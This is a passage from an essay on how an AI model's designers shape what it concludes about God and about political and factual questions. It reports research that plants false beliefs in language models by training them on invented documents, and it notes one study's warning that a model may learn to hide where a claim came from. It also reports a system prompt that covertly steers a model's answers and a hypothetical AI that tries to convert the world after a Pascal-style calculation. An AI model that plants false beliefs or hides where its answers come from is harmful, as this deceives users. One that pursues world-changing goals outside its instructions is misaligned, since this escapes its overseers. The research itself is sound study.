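Swinburne calls a hypothesis simple if it postulates few things, of few kinds, with few and simple properties. God is one thing and has no parts in space. Unlimited power is simpler than a large but limited amount, since a limit would be one more detail to specify. A physical starting state takes up space, obeys several laws and needs constants with very exact values.

The biologist Richard Dawkins argues almost the opposite in *The God Delusion* (2006). He thinks a being able to design a universe and follow the thoughts of everyone in it would have to be at least as complex, and so at least as improbable, as anything it explained. Swinburne seems to measure complexity by how much we have to say to describe God, and Dawkins by how much would have to go on inside such a mind.

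Solomonoff's prior, which measures simplicity by the length of a program, does not settle this for a designer. Nobody knows how to write a program for an all-knowing person, and the prior depends on the choice of reference machine and ignores any God whose acts no program could reproduce. Swinburne accepts that without an objective understanding of simplicity, it would not be an objective matter whether evidence makes a hypothesis probable. Ostrowick (2017) concludes that we cannot fix the priors Swinburne needs, even by appealing to simplicity, but also that physical explanations of the universe do not help the atheist.

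The same difficulty affects the popular reply that our universe is one of a vast number with different laws or starting conditions. If there are enough of them, it is unsurprising that at least one contains life, and we could only find ourselves in one that does. Swinburne answers that whatever produces the universes needs laws of its own, and that God might have made them all, since he has reason to value variety and beauty. A machine that measures simplicity only by the length of the laws could give this multiverse a high prior, because a short set of laws can generate any number of universes, but one that also counts the things a hypothesis postulates could give it a low prior.

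### What would God be expected to do?

The probability of 1/2 that God would make a universe like ours comes from a moral argument. Swinburne thinks people have a kind of goodness that God lacks, because they can choose between good and evil and so form their own characters, and God cannot do evil. But people may also do terrible things. Swinburne judges that making them and not making them would be equally good, and so gives God an even chance of making them. A team that thought no good being would take such a risk with other people's lives might enter 1/100, and its machine's answer would be 16% instead of 91%. The designers' values would then affect what the machine concluded about a question of fact, even if the machine had no goal that concerned God.

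Swinburne grants that the argument has no force without a theodicy, an explanation of why a good God would allow evil. He believes that suffering on earth gives people chances to help one another, to learn and to make serious choices, and that a good God could permit it for these reasons if it was limited in length and intensity. He assigns zero probability to God creating beings who suffer pointlessly. If a machine did the same and was certain that even one case of suffering was pointless, its probability that God exists would fall to zero, whatever the rest of the universe was like.

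Many theists reply that we shouldn't expect to see the point of every evil. A two-year-old cannot see why her parents let a doctor hurt her, and the gap between God's understanding and ours would be far greater. Philosophers call this position sceptical theism. Climenhaga, in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts, We Can't Tell Whether God Exists*, argues that it leads to agnosticism, because if we have no idea how probable the world's evils are if God exists, we can't say how probable God's existence is given those evils.

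For example, suppose a machine starts with a 50% probability that God exists and thinks the world's evils had a 10% probability if there is no God. If their probability given God could be anything from 0 to 100%, the machine's final probability for God could be anything from 0 to 91%. *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (2025) accepts Climenhaga's argument and recommends that sceptical theists should admit that we can judge how likely the whole collection of evils would be if God existed, though they can still deny that we can judge this for a single evil.

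So designers also have to decide whether a machine must assign a precise probability to every claim. If it must, it will reach some conclusion about God, even if the number is more or less made up. A machine that can use a range of probabilities instead may report that it cannot tell.

One might also expect a loving God to make himself known, yet many people find no sign of him. A theist could object that this is just the problem of evil again, so an answer to one answers both. Anderson and Russell (2021) respond to this objection in Bayesian terms in *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*. If God's apparent absence is partly the same evidence as evil, a machine that treated it as entirely new would count the shared part twice, but a machine that ignored it might miss relevant evidence.

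### Two men with the same prior

Starting at a 50% probability that God exists may not make a machine fair, because its answer also depends on how it weighs the evidence. Stephen Unwin, a risk consultant, started at 50% in his book *The Probability of God* (2003) and got 67%. Shermer (2004), in *God's Number Is Up*, also started at 50% and considered the same six kinds of evidence, but got 2%. Each man gave every kind of evidence a likelihood ratio, where a number above 1 favours God.

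| Evidence | Unwin | Shermer |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise goodness | 10 | 0.5 |
| People do evil | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nature causes suffering | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Miracles within nature, such as answered prayers | 2 | 1 |
| Miracles that break the laws of nature, such as a resurrection | 1 | 0.5 |
| People have religious experiences | 2 | 0.1 |
| All six multiplied together | 2 | 0.00025 |

Shermer's own figures give about 0.025%, not 2%. The odds from the two sets of numbers differ by a factor of 8,000. Both sets use the same figure for natural suffering, which many people consider the best evidence against God. Their different figures for the recognition of goodness account for a factor of 20, and those for religious experience account for another 20. Shermer thinks morality evolved and that religious belief has social and cultural causes, so he doesn't need God to explain either. A designer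 who shared this theory could pass it on to a machine without mentioning God, by teaching it that morality evolved.

Neither man claims much for his answer. Unwin writes that his answer reflects his own assessment of the evidence. Shermer considers such calculations an entertaining exercise and thinks that science cannot settle whether God exists.

### Belief without argument

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat God as a hypothesis. The John Templeton Foundation's *Religious Epistemology* (2021) lists, as a central question in the field, whether we need arguments to know that God exists. Plantinga, who argued that an accident of birth does not discredit a faith, is the best-known philosopher who thinks we don't need them.

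In "Reason and Belief in God" (1983), Plantinga points out that we hold many beliefs without inferring them from others. For example, you remember having breakfast and so believe that you had it. He calls such beliefs basic, and properly basic if it is reasonable to hold them without inferring them. Someone who looks at the stars may likewise find herself believing that God made all this, without having argued her way to that conclusion. Plantinga holds that her belief can be properly basic too. It has grounds, because an experience prompted it, and she might have to give it up if she met a strong enough objection.

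Plantinga's opponents often held that a basic belief is reasonable only if it is self-evident, obvious to the senses, or about one's own present state of mind in a way that rules out error. Plantinga replied that this rule does not meet its own standard. It is not self-evident, obvious to the senses, or about anyone's state of mind, and nobody has shown how to infer it from beliefs that qualify.

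Suppose the atheists build a machine that accepts only what it can infer from evidence that anyone can inspect. This rule would exclude Plantinga's kind of belief before the machine had considered any facts about religion, although the atheists may regard the rule as neutral, and it would protect the machine from a lot of nonsense. If God does make himself known to people directly, the machine can learn of it only by studying those people from outside. The atheists also have to make exceptions to the rule, because the machine must trust its own memory before it can infer anything. They could defend treating memory differently by pointing out that the machine can check its memories against other records, while people who sense God's presence have no comparable check. That is a reasonable argument, but the atheists have already decided for the machine whether sensing God's presence can justify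 belief.

The usual objection to Plantinga is that if belief in God needs no argument, neither does belief in the Great Pumpkin. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises from the pumpkin patch every Halloween to bring toys to children. Plantinga, who raised the objection himself, answered that rejecting one rule about basic beliefs doesn't oblige anyone to accept all of them, just as we can recognise nonsense without a definition of meaning. He thinks we should collect clear examples of beliefs that are and are not properly basic, and look for a rule that fits them. Christians will count belief in God as properly basic, and they needn't adopt an atheist's list of examples. They may also think that God gave people a natural tendency to believe in him, whereas there is no Great Pumpkin and no natural tendency to believe in one.

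This is a fair answer to someone who claims that Christians must also accept belief in the Great Pumpkin. It is less useful to a designer who wants a machine to find out whether Christians are right. The devout team and the atheists would start from different lists of examples, and each machine would arrive at a rule that supported its builders' beliefs.

Plantinga's later theory of knowledge raises a further problem for machines. He argued that a belief is knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly, according to a design plan that successfully aims at truth. He thinks God is ultimately responsible for the human plan, but people draw up a machine's. The devout team could train its machine to affirm God's existence whenever it read a description of the night sky. The machine would then believe in God without argument, but it would believe this whether or not God existed,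 much as Joyce's pill produces a belief about Waterloo regardless of who won. Plantinga could reply that if the team knew there was a God, it might pass this knowledge on, as parents do, though the machine's belief would then be only as good as the team's.

### Revelation that arrives as text

Even if a machine cannot share people's experiences of God, it can read about them. Jäger describes two principles that Swinburne applies to such experiences. According to the principle of credulity, if something seems to someone to be present, it probably is, unless there is a special reason for doubt. According to the principle of testimony, other people's experiences are probably as they report them. A woman who senses God's presence needs only the first principle, but a machine that reads her account needs both. Swinburne thinks such experiences make God's existence more probable than not, unless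 the other evidence already makes it very improbable.

Jäger objects that an experience cannot count against every rival explanation of it. Suppose a machine starts at 50% for God and thinks a woman has a 20% chance of an experience of God's presence if he exists and a 5% chance if he doesn't. If she reports one and the machine believes she had it, its probability for God rises to 80%. But the probability that there is no God and she has the experience anyway also rises, from 2.5% to 20%. Her experience is part of that possibility, so it cannot be a reason to reject it. The experience supports God only because the machine already assumed that such experiences are less likely if he doesn't exist. Unwin made that assumption, and Shermer made the opposite one.

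How much a machine loses by having only text depends on the religion. Many Muslims regard the inimitable language of the Qur'an as evidence that it comes from God, and a language model can study that language directly, though it may miss what a listener hears in a recitation. The evidence for Jesus's resurrection consists largely of ancient documents, so a machine is hardly worse off than a historian. But a Quaker who waits in silence for God would probably say that reading about this practice is no substitute for doing it.

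Some believers add that God becomes evident only to those who first commit themselves, by praying or joining a community. A machine that won't try this until it is convinced resembles Leike and Hutter's agent, which never left its fixed policy and so never discovered what would have happened if it had. The machine's makers may have good reasons to keep it from committing itself to a religion as an experiment, since many religions ask for such a commitment and people who make one sometimes deceive themselves.

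A text might also be a genuine message from God and still be unreliable. Wielenberg argues in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* that the world contains a great deal of evil we can't explain, and that the Christian God has a record of deceiving people about future events. He thinks that together they cast doubt on God's word. Christians will dispute his reading of that record. A machine could compare the relevant passages, but it would again need a view of what a good God would do in order to judge whether God ever had good reason to deceive.

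### Infinite stakes

A machine might act on a religion that it thinks is almost certainly false. *Could an AI be Religious?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The physical universe has room for only a finite number. The AI gives a probability of 0.05% to the claim that Catholicism is true and that it will receive infinitely many paperclips if it converts the whole world. Its expected reward from converting everyone is then

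0.0005 × ∞ = ∞

An infinite reward outweighs anything a factory could produce, so the AI becomes a missionary. The argument adapts Pascal's Wager, in which the French mathematician Blaise Pascal urged people to bet on God because they had an infinite reward to gain and only finite pleasures to lose. A machine that maximised human wellbeing might try to baptise everyone for the same reason. The atheists' machine might do the same if it gave an infinite reward of this kind any probability above zero.

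One commenter replied that religion has no special status here, because a programmer can make an algorithm assign infinite value to anything. The post's author answered that nobody had programmed an infinite value into the machine in the example. The machine assigns each paperclip a finite value, and the infinity comes from its prediction of what the world might contain, which would make its behaviour hard to foresee.

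The commenter also pointed out that other beliefs predict infinite outcomes, and that Catholicism, which makes many detailed claims, is less likely to be true than simpler beliefs. The author countered that supposing any given set of actions would bring an infinite reward is no simpler than supposing that avoiding them would, so simplicity alone can't show which is more likely. But the existence of religions is weak evidence, and it might be enough to favor one over the other.

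It isn't clear that this rescues the argument. A one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite reward still has infinite expected value, and even if the machine does nothing, there is some tiny chance that the world will be converted without its help. Every action then has the same infinite value, so the calculation can't be used to choose between them. The designers could add a rule that the machine should choose whichever action has the highest probability of an infinite reward. But then the difference between a probability of 0.05% for one church and 0.049% for another would determine everything the machine did, and a difference that small could easily come from the prior.

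Designers can avoid all this by limiting how much value the AI can assign to any outcome. Suppose that converting the world would use up everything the AI needs to make paperclips. If the limit is a thousand times the value of the paperclips the AI could otherwise make, a 0.05% chance of reaching it is worth half as much as those paperclips, and the AI builds its factory. If the limit is ten thousand times their value, the same chance is worth five times as much as the paperclips, and the AI tries to convert the world. So a designer who chooses the limit for purely technical reasons may decide whether the AI acts as if it believed the religion.

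The machine could preach every day while remaining 99.95% sure that the doctrine was false. But if it thought the reward required sincere faith, it would have a reason to make itself believe. Pascal advised doubters to go to Mass and take holy water until belief came. A machine that could choose its own training data might find it easier than a person does to change its beliefs.

The post also suggests that an AI that wanted to be moral might give great weight to revelation, because facts about the world don't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, and revelation is one of the few ways to get from facts to obligations. But "God has commanded this" is also a claim of fact, so an AI that accepted it would still need some reason to think that it ought to obey God.

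### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a different reason for an AI to look beyond its makers' values. He thinks humanity probably shares the cosmos with a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations or superintelligent machines in distant parts of the universe, the programmers of a simulation that we live in, or one or more gods. These beings may have norms that they expect one another to follow, as countries have the Geneva Convention.

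Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect such norms. Doing so could be prudent, because the host might be able to affect what happens to us. It could also be good manners, just as a guest follows the rules of the house even if they seem odd, or a passenger in a sleeping compartment leaves the window open if everyone else asks. And if there are moral truths, Bostrom sees no reason to think that our species, with its troubled history, would be better at finding them than beings who far surpass us in almost everything else.

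Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be better than we are at working out what the norms are and understanding the reasons for them. He therefore thinks it may be objectionable and unwise to insist that human norms prevail at any cost. This is an argument against either team permanently fixing its own outlook in a machine. Bostrom would like people to raise an AI as good parents raise a child, to be a decent citizen of a community larger than the family. But this still depends on the designers wanting it, because a machine they gave no interest in anyone else's norms might discover those norms and ignore them.

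The argument appeals to some religious readers. Cannon writes as a Mormon and a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will take people beyond their present limits. His *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* reprints Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". He thinks the host plays the role of God, even if it isn't called God, and that it is incoherent to trust that humanity will become superhuman while doubting that superhuman beings already exist. He finds Bostrom's picture close to Mormon scripture, in which the gods prefer influence to compulsion and help others become like them.

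Many other believers would not accept this as God, since a group of distant civilisations did not create everything and need not be good. Swinburne would count it among the limited gods, to which he gave a much lower prior probability. A machine that accepted Bostrom's argument could therefore, without changing its beliefs, answer yes if Cannon asked whether God exists and no if Swinburne asked.

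*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea depends on five successive assumptions. The host's members must be rational in some sense we would recognise, be able to coordinate across enormous distances, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must also be binding on us, or at least wise to follow, and an AI must be able to discover them. An AI that gave each assumption a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, would give all five together a probability of about 33%. The essay also points out that a rule which holds only because a stronger party can impose it is domination, not a norm, so we might have a prudent reason to obey it but hardly a moral one.

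Humility is of little use to a machine without information about what the host wants. Bostrom acknowledges that unless the host communicates with us, we may have to rely on our own thinking about morality. He does suggest imagining how a question would look to beings with a different history, but a machine would imagine this using concepts learnt from people. The essay reports early tests in which different families of language models settled into different attitudes towards these questions. The models also tended to keep a human-centred point of view, and written principles did not easily change this.

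## How do the makers of today's language models shape what the models say is true?

Different companies' models also differ in their political attitudes, which researchers have measured much more than their religious ones. In political disputes, as in religious ones, people who disagree about the answer often disagree about what counts as evidence. Political disputes are easier to study because we often know roughly what answer a company's government or owner would like.

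### Nineteen models describe the same people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 language models to describe 3,991 politically important people. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers questioned each model in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. The study included only people born after 1850 who had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages.

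Many earlier studies gave models political questionnaires, but a small change of wording can change the answers. Buyl and colleagues instead asked a model to describe someone, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets. They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description of him as neutral.

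American models prompted in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's.

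The researchers gave the people 61 kinds of political tag, such as being for or against the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag. A single line accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. That percentage doesn't measure how large the differences were. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these models.

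One difficulty is that each model marked its own work. Two models might describe Snowden in the same words, but one might call the description positive and the other neutral. The researchers subtracted each group's overall average, which corrects for a model that marks everyone generously, but not for one that marks only some people generously, such as trade unionists.

Even if the scores are accurate, they do not show that the creators' beliefs caused them. The study partly separates the effect of the maker from the effect of the prompt's language, because the same model described the same people in several languages and its scores changed. But comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English changes both at once. The study also can't separate the effect of the text a company trained on from the effect of what it did to the model afterwards, and nobody asked the engineers,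 raters or executives what they believed. Buyl and colleagues state that they did not try to identify causes, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. Their title therefore goes beyond what they measured. They also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, which most people would not guess from the companies' reputations.

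*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the position of a model's makers, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model shows. Buyl and colleagues measured only the last. For example, a company full of committed socialists might try hard to build an even-handed model, but the result might still lean left or right.

### Before and after post-training

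One way to look for causes is to compare a model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven small models, four from China, two from the United States and one from France. They wrote 79 short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. Each model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and based their main results on the 31 stories for which most models gave compatible answers to the two questions.

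The table shows the four Chinese models' results in English. The percentages are the researchers' average scores converted into a chance of siding with China, so 50% is neutral.

| Model and maker | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% |

Alibaba trained Qwen mainly on Chinese text, but the model was close to neutral until post-training. This is good evidence against the theory that a model favours China because it was trained on a lot of Chinese text. The three Western models all moved against China. Of the seven models, all but Yi moved in the direction one would expect from their makers' countries.

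Six out of seven is weak evidence, since seven coin tosses give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. The result looks stronger when the size of each change is included (p = 0.032), but much of that comes from Qwen, the only one of the four that ended up clearly on China's side. GLM's low starting figure is hard to interpret because Zhipu may already have given that version some of the training that normally comes later. Bladon and Bent also concede that the early versions might have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

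Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre, while five models without post-training did not. But those five answered so incoherently that he considered their results inconclusive.

The language of the prompt also mattered. The French model, Mistral, took France's side only when prompted in French. But in English it gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 9%, so we can't infer much from which one it preferred. Five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, but on average the change was not reliably larger than in the same models before post-training, so some of it may come from what people write in Chinese.

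If most of the preference comes from post-training, it comes from a stage the company closely controls. We still don't know whose beliefs are responsible. Alibaba's staff might sincerely think China is usually in the right, or they might have trained Qwen to satisfy the authorities. They might also have used raters who preferred certain answers without anyone noticing.

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with rival accounts from the American, British, Soviet and Chinese points of view. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

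### One ideology or many positions?

Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a national survey. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different subjects cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. If a model had absorbed its makers' ideology, we might expect its answers to be more consistent across subjects.

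When the researchers repeated a question in the same words, the models nearly always gave the same answer, so random answering does not explain the inconsistency. A model can have a fairly stable position on each subject without having an ideology that connects them. The researchers point out that most voters are like this too, and the people who build a model may be no more consistent. The inconsistency is therefore evidence against the idea that companies install a complete worldview, but companies could still influence many separate answers.

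Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, argue that earlier tests create some of the bias they find by making the model agree or disagree when it would otherwise decline to answer. They let the models respond freely to 105 statements and used a second language model to sort each response into agreement, disagreement or refusal. They first measured how often each model declined to take a side, then estimated which way the remaining answers leaned. The standard models often declined. The "perceived" bias the researchers report therefore depends on how the second model classified the answers.

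The evidence comes from only two models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama, and companies have long since released better ones. A model may also decline to answer because its makers trained it to. If a company trained its model to avoid questions about abortion but answer questions about slavery, it would show users which of the two it regarded as settled.

De Bie thinks neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", since any answer a model gives must emphasise some things over others. This is persuasive for emphasis and warmth. Two biographies of Snowden can both be accurate even if only one author admires him. But when a question has a true answer, we can judge a model's bias against that answer rather than against somebody's politics. The political studies mostly measure a model's sympathies. To learn whether designers can change what a model treats as fact, researchers have to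 plant a claim they know to be false.

### Training on invented documents

In *Believe It or Not*, researchers planted 24 such claims. Some were about recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were technical claims that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A few were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. For each claim, they trained a separate copy of a Llama model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

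The models came to treat most of the plausible claims as true, using them in practical tasks and in estimates that depended on them only indirectly. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers also told the models that their training had included something false and to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claims for four turns. The models kept most of the planted beliefs in both cases.

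Giving a reasoning model from the Qwen family more room to think, up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), barely changed its belief in the planted claims. When it thought about cakes, it noted that 350°F was the common advice and still decided on 450°F. It endorsed the claim in a weak sense, because it had examined the claim and kept it, but it believed the claim only because of what the designers had chosen to train it on.

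Models did not consistently treat the blatant falsehoods as true. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find errors in a text. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell true statements from planted falsehoods using the model's internal activity. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

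Stating a false claim in the prompt was much less effective than training the model on it. The model would go along with the claim for a while but often abandon it under pressure. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to fix this by training one model to accept any claim in a specially marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim, and then gave it new claims.

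When asked simple questions, the untrained model acted on a new claim without attributing it to the prompt only 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The trained model's internal activity showed little sign that it treated the claims as false. But when a user pushed back, it gave up its beliefs more easily than models trained on one claim each.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. Its scores improved, but they warn that this training also makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may only have learnt to hide where the claim came from. They worked mostly with a small model, and a larger one might be easier or harder to fool.

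These experiments suggest that designers can implant a false claim most securely when the model has learned little that conflicts with it. The devout team could probably train its model to believe that the fourth-century bishop wrote the letter, because few other documents would mention the matter. The team would presumably have more trouble implanting the claim that the earth is six thousand years old, which conflicts with a great deal of geology and astronomy. The existence of God differs from both cases because the training text contains many arguments on each side and no agreed answer. Neither experiment tested a claim about God, and *Believe It or Not* leaves moral beliefs for future work.

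### Grok and Elon Musk

Musk often says publicly what he thinks Grok should conclude, so we can compare his opinions with Grok's answers. In June 2025, Grok wrote in reply to a user of X, Musk's social network, that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false, accused Grok of parroting the media, and wrote that he was working on it.

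In early July, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI presumably wanted only a blunter Grok, so a few words in a prompt had changed the model's behaviour much more than the company intended.

xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and allowed it one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to consult Musk. xAI explained that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it did not have one. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for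 what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

If this explanation is right, nobody at xAI had to tell Grok what Musk thought about Israel, because the model worked out for itself whose view to adopt. This novel reasoning made Grok's answer depend more on its owner. xAI responded by adding an instruction that Grok's answers should come from its independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

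Musk's attempts to change Grok's politics had mixed results. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the findings. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of its answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of seven chatbots, in which only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington changed.

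In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six leading models on political questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok also leaned left.

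This can be consistent with the finding by Buyl and colleagues that Grok was at the conservative end of the American models. They compared models with one another, and a model can be to the right of its competitors and still lean left on a test about American politics. They also tested a version of Grok from 2024. Gemini was at the progressive end in their study but was the most balanced in the Post's, so either Google changed it a good deal in between or the two tests measure different things.

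Musk, who owns xAI, has complained publicly about Grok's answers, but a year later it still leaned left. xAI could probably build a consistently right-wing Grok if it wanted nothing else, since Rozado found that a modest amount of politically slanted training data could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. But xAI also wants a model that answers other questions well and that businesses will pay for. The Grok case therefore shows how hard it is to change some of a model's opinions without side effects. It is weaker evidence that the model reached those opinions from its training text, independently of the people who trained it.

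### What Anthropic and OpenAI write down

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to serve people on different sides of moral and political divides, much as a mediator or civil servant would. Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not normally volunteer its opinions on the most divisive issues. This applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state the answer plainly, even if some people dislike it.

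Anthropic holds Claude to a high standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. But explaining how believers understand a religious teaching doesn't count as endorsing it, so Claude can explain the Trinity to a student without claiming it is true.

Claude may disagree with Anthropic. The company writes that it wants to hear about such disagreements, including any with the constitution itself, and that Claude can refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. But Claude must not try to get its way by lying to the company, sabotaging its work or resisting correction. Anthropic hopes that its own mistakes will not limit Claude's ethics. It also recognises that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, since Anthropic trained Claude on it. For the same reason, when the atheists' machine reviewed the books its builders had chosen and judged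 the choice fair, its judgement was weak evidence that the choice was fair.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes its "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules limit what other companies can tell the model to do, and those companies' instructions limit what users can ask. In February 2025 OpenAI added a section on seeking the truth together with the user. Under that section, the model should not steer people towards an agenda of its own, and by default it should describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, especially those with reliable evidence behind them. On moral questions it should usually give the relevant background without taking a stance, though it should state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

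The Model Spec gives a model less room to act on its own moral conclusions. The model can point out a problem or refuse some requests, but OpenAI does not want it to pursue goals outside its instructions, even the goal of benefiting humanity. This will reassure people who distrust the judgement of AI systems, though anyone who distrusts OpenAI's judgement may prefer a model with more freedom to object.

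Under either document, a model asked whether God exists would presumably describe the main positions without choosing one. Even that answer depends on the designers' judgment that the question is open. Some atheists think the evidence against God is about as clear as the evidence against astrology, and some believers think reason alone can prove God's existence. Both would consider a balanced answer a mistake. The companies can reply that they serve people of every faith and none, and that informed people disagree. Those are good reasons for the model to be reticent, but they don't show that it has examined the arguments and found them evenly matched.

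Government rules also affect what companies train their models to output. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and has forbidden content that incites people to overthrow the state. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that requires the language models US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a biased ideology. Social Science Space's *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025) objects that a government contradicts itself if it demands unbiased AI while dictating how AI should discuss that subject. A defender could answer that forbidding companies to build in one doctrine is different from imposing another, but officials would still have to decide which claims are doctrine and which are fact. Unlike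 the Chinese rule, the American order covers only models the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else.

It is uncertain how well such rules work when given to a model as written instructions. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Some studies found that stating values explicitly made unsafe answers less frequent. Others found that models follow broad values their makers have trained into them, like helpfulness, more reliably than values a user specifies. The American order and a European code of practice both treat system prompts as something officials can inspect or regulate. Neumann and colleagues warn that this could give regulators a false sense of control, because a model may not do what the company's prompt tells it to do.

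## What do today's models say about religion, and why?

Adding one sentence to a system prompt usually changes how a model answers questions about religion. Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested this in *Don't Change My View* with pairs of system prompts. In about three quarters of the pairs, one prompt was neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant," and the other added a sentence giving the model one of 20 outlooks, including those of Christians, Hindus, Satanists and atheists. In the remaining pairs, the two prompts were identical, so that the researchers could see how often their method raised a false alarm.

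Under each prompt, the models answered five general questions, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws. The researchers converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each prompt and measured how much the two averages differed. They then shuffled the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The method detected 73 of 77 real changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. For each model, it raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged pairs.

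These results show that the answers changed, but not that the models came to believe anything new. Many of the added sentences told the model to answer as a believer would, so a model that did so was following instructions. The method is also sensitive to trivial differences, and even a typing error in a system prompt can make it report a change. It would probably also report one if a model began every answer with a blessing but gave the same opinions as before.

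Kröger and Barkett's example about abortion is more troubling. Given a neutral prompt, a model listed what most people agree on and the main points of dispute. The other prompt described the model as a respected member of a conservative Christian community, whose faith should subtly influence its answers but never appear in them. Given this prompt, it wrote that societies should protect "the most vulnerable and defenseless", and recommended adoption and support for families. Someone who read only this answer could not tell that the model had been given this instruction.

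Users can steer a model too. For his essay *When AI finds God*, Andrew Bennett led ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through a chain of arguments for theism. His *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) reports that Gemini ranked Islam first until he pressed it about the Resurrection. The ranking therefore reflects the order of his questions more than any independent view of Gemini's.

Researchers can leave the system prompt empty and word the same question in opposite ways to see what models say when they aren't steered toward an answer.

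### Advice to someone who wants to convert

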